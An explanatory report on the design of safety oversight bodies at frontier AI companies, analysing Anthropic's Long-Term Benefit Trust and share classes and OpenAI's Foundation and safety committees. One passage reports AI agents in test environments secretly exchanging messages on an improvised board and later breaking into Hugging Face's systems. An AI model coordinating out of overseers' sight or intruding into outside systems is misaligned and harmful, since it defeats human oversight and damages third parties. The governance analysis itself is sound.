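# Safety oversight bodies inside frontier AI companies: how to design them and how to judge them

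## What a safety oversight body is and where it sits in a company

A safety oversight body is a board, committee, council or trust that an AI company creates inside or alongside itself. Its tasks include checking how the company handles severe risks from its models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT, or the Trust). It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require the company to halt a model's release. Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust into investment documents in 2021 and published the design in 2023. The SSC has had its present authority since September 2024. OpenAI then restructured in October 2025, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

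A safety oversight body's power depends mostly on where it sits in the company's chain of control, in which each person can appoint, instruct or dismiss the next.

### The chain of control

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had rated Astra, a model it was preparing to release, Critical for hacking ability. No earlier OpenAI model had that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned a broad release, but with the full cyber abilities open only to a limited group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026).

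No rule determined in advance whether the precautions were good enough, so somebody had to judge. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which applied to Astra, contained no safeguards for a Critical model, only a commitment to halt further development until the company had specified some. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that follows OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the company gave Astra its rating before updating the framework to include those safeguards.

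Such a decision starts with staff, who test the model and report what it can do and how well the safeguards hold. OpenAI's Preparedness team monitored catastrophic risks until August 2026, when the company dissolved it and moved its duties to other groups, according to a summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The staff reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others.

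The group's recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can also decide without them. The framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

The board of directors sits above the chief executive and selects and oversees the company's leaders. Directors do not run the company from day to day, but they can give the chief executive an order or appoint a replacement. Boards do much of their work through committees, small groups of directors who take on one subject, such as audit or executive pay. A committee has whatever powers the full board delegates to it. Under OpenAI's framework, the board's safety committee can review release decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or impose a different course. As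 written, the framework lets the chief executive's decision stand unless directors step in.

The people who elect the directors are at the top. In an ordinary company, these are the stockholders, who own it. They do not vote on whether to release a product, but as Anthropic explained in its 2023 announcement of the Trust, they can also remove directors and sue them for failing in their legal duties, and companies often pay directors in shares. All of this pushes a board toward the stockholders' financial interest.

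Anthropic and OpenAI have both altered this top link. At Anthropic, the Trust elects and removes four of the seven directors through a special share. The Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders, holds 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Investors who buy the listed shares divide the remaining votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a line of the prospectus saying that these investors generally cannot change the outcome of an election "regardless of how they vote".

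OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is a charity that controls a business. A charity has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to its stated mission, and a state attorney general represents the public whom the mission is meant to serve. The Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Only the Foundation can appoint these directors, but Not For Private Gain noted that it is not alone in being able to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its material assets, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which settled the terms of the restructuring. The parent and the business are less separate than these powers suggest, since most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board and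 the Foundation owned 26% of the company's equity when the restructuring closed.

A release decision is harder to trace through Anthropic's chain. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such a decision to go to the board (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

### What a public benefit corporation changes

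Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a specific public purpose written into its founding document. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

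The PBC form gives directors clearer legal room to favor the public over stockholders. Lawyers disagree about how far an ordinary corporation's board may do this, but a PBC's board can justify holding back a profitable model for the public's sake by citing its duty to balance interests. That duty does not put safety first, so the board could also cite it to justify releasing the model. The form also doesn't give the people in the second group a vote or a right to sue. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the form lets directors lawfully weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to anyone who represents it, and gave this as its reason for adding the Trust.

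OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule for safety and security decisions, in which they must consider only the company's mission and not the stockholders' financial interests. Both the California memorandum and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include this condition.

### Four kinds of body

Oversight bodies fall into four kinds according to where they join the chain.

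A management council consists of employees and sits below the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example. Its members see the evidence early and understand it. They can make colleagues do more work, because the group approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm and can call for deeper testing. However, the group cannot stop a release, and its members depend on the person they advise for their seats.

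Board committees sit above the chief executive, so they can compel management to the extent the board has authorized. The SSC is unusual because it belongs to the board of the parent, the Foundation, rather than the board of the company that builds the models. The SSC can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The California memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. A committee generally cannot bind the board that created it. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority, which implies that it can make such a change.

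Appointing directors gives an outside body power over who sits on the board, but no direct power over the company's decisions. Anthropic's Trust is the clearest example. Its share lets it vote on the directors assigned to it and, in general, on nothing else that stockholders decide. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. That is a slow process when a release is a few days away. It may suit Anthropic's aim of shaping its leaders' incentives over years; the company said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the Trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees can also request information from the company and receive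 advance notice of certain major actions. The OpenAI Foundation also appoints directors, but it has a committee that can intervene in a single release.

Advisory panels sit outside the chain. In December 2025 OpenAI said it would establish a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group to bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with its teams (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). Such a panel can tell a company things its staff do not know, but the company is free to ignore the advice.

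### Extreme risks and the case for a separate check

The dangers in question are much larger than an offensive answer or a faulty product. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One example is a model that gives someone with only basic training enough help to make a known biological weapon. Another is a model that can break into hardened computer systems on its own, which could let a single attacker disable critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, uses a lower bar. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The difference matters to anyone writing an oversight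 body's mandate (the written statement of what it may and must do), because "extreme risk" without a number could refer to either level of harm.

Anthropic's 2023 argument against leaving such risks to the ordinary chain of command rested on externalities, which are costs that a transaction imposes on people who took no part in it. Victims of an attack that an AI company's model made possible cannot bargain with the company over price and terms, as its customers, workers and suppliers can, and they have no vote for its directors. As these costs grow, there is less reason to expect a board that answers only to stockholders to take them into account. Anthropic added that commercial success and public benefit usually align, so the argument applies to the rare decisions where they conflict, such as whether to spend another month on tests while a rival launches. Commercial pressure can also affect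 the overseers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, said of the OpenAI directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Secrecy is another reason to have an internal oversight body, because outsiders cannot object to a danger in a model they do not know exists. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not grasp what it meant. The agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack on July 21. Between the team's discovery and that disclosure, only people inside the company could have asked questions. An oversight body with access to internal reports is one of the few ways to ensure that those people include someone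 with a duty to the public. Getting that access is the hard part, though, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs.

The third reason, thin regulation, has weakened since Anthropic designed its Trust. Morley and colleagues described founders who believed that AI companies did not yet face the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. California now has a frontier model law, SB 53, and the European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 sets a low bar, because a company chooses its own safety plan, can change it as needed, and must only avoid violating it or lying about it. Such a law relies heavily on the company's internal procedures, which gives more work to whoever checks them. At OpenAI that includes the SSC, which receives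 material changes to the legal framework for oversight.

A company may still build an oversight body that can't resist it, because the company usually drafts the rules and picks the first members. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### The main bodies in December 2026

The table covers Anthropic and OpenAI. The report covers Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI later, along with how companies divide safety decisions among councils, officers and board committees.

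| Company | Body | Level | Strongest formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside body that appoints directors | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation board | Non-profit parent | Appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the parent's board | Requires safety measures, up to halting a release |
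| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Management council | Recommends; the chief executive decides |
| OpenAI | Frontier Risk Council (announced December 2025) | Advisory panel | Advises only |

An oversight body can have formal power and still be unable to make its decisions last. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

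Anyone who designs a safety oversight body, or has to judge one, therefore needs answers to more than the question of what it may do on paper:

1. How much power does the body have over the board of directors?
2. Who can override it, whether by overruling its decisions, changing its rules or dissolving it?
3. Does its mandate let it halt a release, and on what grounds?
4. Which safety decisions belong to councils and officers, and which must reach a board committee?
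5. Who chooses the members, and what do they stand to gain from the company's success?
6. What safety information reaches them, and how soon?
7. What has the body done when a hard case arrived?
8. To whom do its members answer if they fail?
9. How much credit should a company get for rules that outsiders cannot read?

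## Giving a body power over the board: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and dismiss most of Anthropic's directors, so it has more power than any advisory panel. That power comes from a trust, a special share and a clause in the company's founding document.

### How the Trust gets its power

Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so a body of experts needs stock to have any power over a board. In 2023, Anthropic described its solution as "a different kind of stockholder", one that holds its stock to further the company's mission.

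The first step was to create an owner for the stock. In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Most trusts have named beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set them up. Morley and colleagues used a purpose trust, which a Delaware statute permits and which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. The form suits a body meant to act for humanity at large, because nobody could list everyone it should benefit. The Trust has seats for five voting trustees, who make its decisions. A Delaware trust institution serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts.

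The Trust has the same purpose as Anthropic, so the trustees must use their powers to see that the company responsibly strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation. Trustees who wanted to delay a profitable model would have to justify the delay as part of that balance.

The wording of the public benefit purpose is also broad, and Anthropic has changed it once. In its 2021 founding document, the company promised to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), a programmer who read copies obtained from the state of Delaware. Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording names a risk or sets a test that a model must pass, so the trustees must decide what the purpose requires in each case.

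Second, when Anthropic closed its Series C funding round, it amended its certificate of incorporation to add Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The certificate is the founding document that sets the rights of each class of stock. Management can usually rewrite a company policy, but a right in the certificate binds everyone who later buys stock, and the company can change it only through a formal amendment. The lawyers also wrote a single set of amendment procedures into the certificate, the Trust agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. Otherwise, someone who could not change the Trust's rights in one document might have done so through another.

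Class T stock began with a very small financial claim on Anthropic but now has none, so the Trust gains nothing when the company's value rises. The Trust originally held 1,000 Class T shares, which Anthropic combined into one on September 17, 2026.

The third step was to define the stock's powers, which let the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Removal matters because directors spend far more time with the company's executives than with the trustees, and may come to share the executives' view of what is safe enough. A director whom the trustees can remove has a reason to keep listening to them after the appointment.

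The certificate also requires Anthropic to tell the Trust in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the version in force before the share sale: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees cannot veto these actions, but the notice gives them time to raise an objection with the directors they elected, who may be able to stop the action by a board vote.

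### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic handed over board seats gradually. The Trust's 2021 predecessor, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the interval to rework the legal structure and look for trustees.

Under the 2023 plan, the Trust would first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Each increase would come after a set period or when Anthropic reached a fundraising milestone, and the Trust would be able to elect a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. Anthropic also gave investors from the Series C round onward their own board seat, so that their views would still be heard as the Trust elected more directors.

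Anthropic gave two reasons for moving slowly. The Trust was an experiment, and Anthropic wanted a chance to correct mistakes before the trustees controlled the board. It also supposed that a young company often works best with simple governance, and that checks become more important as the company's effects on society grow. The fundraising milestones fit the second reason, because a company that raises more money can build more powerful models and has more investors expecting a return.

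The drawback of the phase-in is that the trustees had the least power while Anthropic was forming its habits and writing its first safety policies. Any company that copies the phase-in should also copy the four-year limit. If the phase-in depended only on fundraising milestones, a company that raised money more slowly than planned, or in a form that did not count toward them, could postpone the trustees' majority indefinitely.

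### Who sits on the board

The board has since grown to seven seats, four of them assigned to the Trust. The table shows the directors as loops listed them on October 7, 2026, shortly before the share sale.

| Who elected them | Directors |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (four seats) | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; one seat vacant |
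| Common stockholders (two seats) | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president |
| Preferred stockholders (one seat) | Yasmin Razavi |

Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan. It did not say who had appointed Liddell, and loops placed him in the Trust's group by elimination. The vacancy began when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026.

The share sale changed who elects the other three directors. Before the sale, investors holding preferred stock chose one of them. Under the structure in Anthropic's October prospectus, stockholders vote together on all three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes, so investors can no longer fill a seat against the founders' wishes. The number of seats allotted to the Trust stayed the same, and Stokel-Walker still put it at four of seven when trading began on November 19.

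The Trust can lose its voting majority on the board when one of its seats is empty. Anthropic's prospectus defines the Trust's majority by the number of board seats, filled or not, so four of seven seats count as a majority even if one of the four is vacant. With one vacant, the Trust had elected only three of the six voting directors. Under the certificate in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had split between the directors the Trust elected and the rest, Dario Amodei's side would therefore have won. A designer can avoid this by requiring the body to fill a vacancy within a fixed time, or by letting its remaining directors cast the missing vote.

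*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the Trust elects only three directors on its own and nominates the seventh, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. Ortutay expected the founders to control that committee. Daniela Amodei sits on it, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the power to elect the board. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board.

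If Ortutay is right, neither side can fill the deciding seat alone. The founders need the Trust to nominate a candidate, and the Trust cannot dismiss a seventh director who starts to side with the founders. If the trustees replaced their other three directors to stop a release, the seventh could join the three whom the founders elected and outvote the newcomers four to three. Of these accounts, only Ortutay's mentions the condition, but Anthropic's own summary is consistent with it, since it says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. The cautious reading is that the Trust fully controls three seats and shares control of the seventh. Anyone who relies on the Trust's majority should check the terms for the seventh seat in the certificate of incorporation.

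### The five classes of stock

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The October prospectus set out five classes of common stock, two of which give their holders a financial stake in the company, while the other three give only voting rights.

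| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other stockholders | Yes | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | No | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
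| T | The Trust (one share) | No | Electing and removing the Trust's directors |

Class A is the stock the public can buy. Anthropic priced it at $83 a share on November 18, and when the offering closed two days later, the company and some existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Class N gives large partners the same financial rights without a vote, so a company such as Google can own a big stake without gaining influence over a competitor's board. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to voting Class A shares.

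Class F separates the founders' votes from their wealth. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, or nearly 1.7 billion together. That is roughly a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figure of 846.8 million shares for a block of about 5%. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, and with ordinary stock they would lose the votes attached to those shares. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote no matter how much they give away or how many new shares Anthropic issues. Their Class A shares also carry votes, so for now they hold somewhat more than 50.1% in total.

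A majority of the founders, meaning four while all seven remain, decides how the Founder LLC votes its share. If no majority can agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Ordinary investors could then settle the outcome, so they lack influence only as long as most of the founders agree.

The Class T share has no expiration date. The Class F share will end once too few founders remain, and the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, which slows a hostile takeover. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if the Class T share passed to someone who is not bound by Anthropic's mission.

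### Why the two majorities do not compete

"A majority of the board" and "50.1% of the vote" apply to different votes, so they don't conflict, as a hypothetical stockholder meeting shows.

Suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares. The Class F share must have 50.1% of the general vote, so it carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 15.06 billion votes. The Class T share has no votes on general matters in either case.

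The meeting has three items:

1. **A proposal from investors that Anthropic release its models faster.** Every Class A share votes in favor, apart from the founders' own. The Founder LLC votes against, and the proposal fails. The Trust has no vote.
2. **The election of the three directors outside the Trust's group.** The founders' candidates win all three seats, even if every other investor opposes them. The Trust again has no vote.
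3. **The election of the Trust's directors.** Only the Class T share counts. The founders could hold 50.1% or 90% of the general vote and it would make no difference, apart from any say they have over the seventh seat through the nominating committee.

Each of the seven directors then has one vote, and the founders' 50.1% does not count in board votes. If the directors split according to who elected them, the Trust's four outvote the other three.

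The Trust's four seats are 57% of the board. This figure and the 50.1% are shares of different totals, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warned against adding them for this reason. The Trust and the founders together elect every director, so the public elects none.

Some decisions require both majorities. Delaware law generally requires the board and then the stockholders to approve a merger. A united majority of Trust-elected directors could therefore block a sale of Anthropic in the board vote, and the founders could block it in the stockholder vote. Stockholders don't vote on model releases, so the founders' votes give them no direct power over those. They influence releases mostly through their jobs, as Dario Amodei runs the company and Daniela Amodei is its president.

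### What the Trust cannot do

According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its prospectus that the Trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. The trustees cannot halt a release, dismiss the chief executive or rewrite the company's safety framework.

This leaves the trustees with two means of influence, which Anthropic describes in its announcement of the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. They select members of the board, and they advise the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. When Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had become a trustee, it called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect, because the trustees can influence development and deployment only through the board and the executives.

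The law also requires directors to use their own judgment in balancing the interests that a public benefit corporation must consider, so the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. The trustees can explain why a model worries them and threaten to replace a director who disagrees. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the board "will have to go through the effort of removing directors" and might be unable to remove a majority. Even if they succeeded in replacing a director, the newcomer would have to overrule the chief executive about a model after only beginning to study it.

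The Trust therefore has to act mainly long before a dangerous model exists. Anthropic's example in 2023 was to give its leaders an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by governments, rather than to reach the market first. Trustees can do this by electing directors who will ask for evidence, set the chief executive's goals accordingly and insist on a procedure for hard cases. Two of the Trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so at least part of this arrangement already exists.

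Observers may disagree about whether the Trust has chosen directors with this work in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, read the whole prospectus and concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The appointments partly support his view, since Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan made their careers outside AI safety. But experience in another dangerous field can be useful. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies must repeatedly decide whether the evidence justifies releasing a product that could kill people. A board with that experience still needs someone who can tell when an AI model has been inadequately tested.

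Mowshowitz also expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they wish for as long as the Class F share lasts, partly because they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. This fits the company's day-to-day operations, which the founders manage and the trustees don't want to. But it may overstate the founders' freedom in a serious dispute, when a board majority elected by the Trust could legally give them orders.

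### Other designs a company could choose

A company that wants its board to take extreme risks seriously has simpler options than a purpose trust with its own class of stock.

**Ordinary independent directors** are the simplest option. The company appoints people who are neither its managers nor close to them, and stockholders elect them in the usual way. Investors understand the arrangement, and a director who performs badly is easy to replace. A company can strengthen it by becoming a public benefit corporation, as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade have done. Gadinis illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the company's apparent value that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation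 could have weighed other considerations.

But such directors, though independent of management, still depend on stockholders. Investors who want a faster release can vote them out, and no one with a different interest has a vote. The design suits companies whose mistakes mainly hurt customers and investors better than companies whose models could harm outsiders.

**Founder super-voting stock** removes the pressure from outside investors. Anthropic's leaders wanted it for that reason, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Founders who care about safety can then accept lower profits for years without fear of losing control of the company. Investors are used to the arrangement. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States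 in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

Ritter's figures show that investors need not lose money by giving founders control. They are not evidence about safety, and the returns may reflect the fact that founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can demand extra votes. Founder stock has an obvious gap as a form of oversight, because the people who would need checking hold the votes. It protects a reckless founder as well as a cautious one, and founders can change their minds, fall out or die.

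**A non-profit parent** gives the overseers the most power. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's whole board, whereas Anthropic's Trust appoints at most a majority. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt an individual release, and investors cannot vote out the Foundation's own directors.

That security worries the company's investors. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's earlier structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose owner, Unilever, could not easily remove its board. Several US states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in a dispute over the brand. One critic said that the board members "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they did to Unilever. This is a serious objection to a safety body too, because overseers who cannot be dismissed for bad judgment are themselves a risk. Employees can also limit a board's power. When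 OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board could not use its legal control to replace them. A trust that elects directors would face the same threat.

Anthropic's Trust is a compromise between these designs. It lets a body that represents the public interest elect directors, whereas ordinary independent directors have no such body electing them. Investors still get a conventional company whose board makes the decisions, and they have evidently accepted the arrangement. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, and then sold its shares to the public. Few companies are attractive enough to get investors to accept such terms, so a smaller AI company might have to concede more.

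A company that mainly fears one bad release should give some body direct authority over releases, whether or not it also creates a trust. A company can also combine designs, as Anthropic has done with the Trust and founder stock. This combination protects both the trustees and the founders from impatient investors, but it also prevents investors from helping to restrain the founders. If the founders became careless, only the Trust could elect a board majority against them, and it might need their consent for the fourth seat.

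## Deciding who may overrule or dissolve the body

An override is any way for stockholders, founders, employees or directors to overrule, change or dissolve an oversight body. Designers take a risk whether or not they include one.

If nobody can remove the overseers, the company has no remedy when they misjudge the evidence, quarrel among themselves or hold back harmless models for years. Unilever could not easily replace the board of Ben & Jerry's, and a critic who spoke to Fortune called this "an ill-considered arrangement" and had assumed that no one would repeat it. But if a company can dismiss its overseers at will, they know they could lose their positions for delaying a profitable model, and they may avoid every decision that would test their independence.

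The obvious compromise is to make an override possible but difficult. The percentage of votes required is a poor guide to the difficulty, because three friendly investors who hold 90% of the votes between them could quickly meet even an 85% requirement. Anyone judging an override also needs to know who holds the votes, and whether the overseers or the directors they chose must agree to it.

### Anthropic's case for a failsafe

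Morley and colleagues described three ways to change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

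One reason for the failsafe was that nobody knew how trustees with this much power over a company would behave. Morley and colleagues called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment", and Anthropic could not have corrected a failed experiment if the trustees could veto every change. The failsafe also protected investors, who were putting money into a company whose board they would not control.

The lawyers made the supermajority required to override the Trust grow over time. They expected Anthropic to learn whether the Trust worked, and they thought the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. An easier override made sense in the early years, when a mistake in the Trust's design was more likely than a catastrophe caused by a model, but it makes less sense as the models become more dangerous.

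The weak point is that stockholders judge whether the experiment has failed. They lose money when the trustees delay a profitable model, so they may call the experiment a failure when it is working as intended. A high voting threshold helps only if people who care about more than the share price hold some of the votes.

### The routes before the share sale

Accounts of the failsafe give its threshold as 75% of the voting power in 2023 and 85% later. Both figures come from a single clause in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation with a built-in increase, so Anthropic did not raise the threshold in response to events. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the figures from a copy obtained from the state of Delaware in 2024.

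| Route | Who had to agree | Trustees' consent |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment with stockholders | Trustees and stockholders | Required |
| Amendment with the board, until the Trust could elect a majority | Trustees and directors | Required |
| Change to the certificate, until November 2025 | 75% of directors, plus either 75% of all votes or a majority in each of three groups of stockholders | Not required by this clause |
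| Change to the certificate, from November 2025 | 75% of directors, plus either 85% of all votes or larger shares of the same groups | Not required by this clause |
| Conversion of Class T stock into ordinary shares | Trustees and supermajorities of several classes | Required |

The three groups were the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock from an early funding round, and the rest of the voting preferred stock. At first, a bare majority of each was enough. From November 2025, the certificate required 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The alternative, a count of all votes together, excluded Class T and non-voting preferred stock.

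The increase came one year after the last step of the Trust's phase-in. According to the definition quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that step was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the step took place in November 2024. If it had raised the money slowly, the lower thresholds could have lasted until May 2028.

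AI Lab Watch considered the lower thresholds "pretty low", but the requirement that 75% of the directors approve was a serious obstacle. It meant four directors on a board of five, or six on a board of seven, so any two could block the change. Once the Trust had elected two directors who supported it, the stockholders could not make the change this way even if they all voted for it. The trustees could also replace a wavering director before the board voted.

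This makes it doubtful that the certificate was the real failsafe. Anthropic had said that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but the trustees' own directors could block a change to the certificate. AI Lab Watch suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the Trust agreement, the contract that sets the trustees' duties and terms. loops reached a similar conclusion after reading the certificate in force in early October 2026. In loops's reading, that version gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust, so any mechanism for dissolving the Trust had to be in the Trust agreement.

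The lawyers had written the same amendment procedures into both documents, which suggests that the Trust agreement also used 75% and 85%. This does not establish whether the agreement also required the directors' approval. The best-supported conclusion is only that, by 2024, these were the thresholds for changing the Trust's rights in the certificate, with the higher one due to apply from November 2025.

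The Trust agreement also gives the right to enforce the Trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited this right and the failsafe as reasons to doubt the trustees' independence. In the LessWrong discussion of the certificate, the post's author later reported being told that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the Trust breaks its rules, but had not verified this. If that is right, a court could order the trustees to follow the agreement, but stockholders could not use the right to punish a decision they merely disliked. Someone needs such a right because a purpose trust has no named beneficiaries who could sue.

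### Founders and employees after the share sale

Before the share sale, critics of the failsafe worried that a few large investors might be able to reach the supermajority by themselves. The sale changed who holds the votes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon had 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google had 13.4%, but both hold non-voting Class N stock. Amazon and Google can no longer contribute to the supermajority unless the law gives Class N a vote.

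Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The founders would act through the Class F share, and the employees through Class E.

The cover page of the prospectus supports part of this account. Anthropic wrote that Class E stock votes "only on certain limited matters", but did not list the matters or give a percentage. Popular AI described these matters as "specified protections". Neither description shows what share of the employees must agree, whether they vote separately from the founders, or whether the directors must also approve. It is also unclear whether "overrule" means dissolving the Trust, changing its powers or reversing one of its choices.

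Those conditions should be in the documents filed with the prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the charter and bylaws as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 and the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Later versions are also worth checking, because the October prospectus carried a warning that its contents might change, and Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, two days before trading began.

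If the employees' agreement is necessary, Class E protects the Trust as well as threatening it, because the founders cannot remove the trustees without first persuading their staff. Many of the staff understand the models better than the trustees do, and some would notice if the founders were trying to get rid of an inconvenient safety check.

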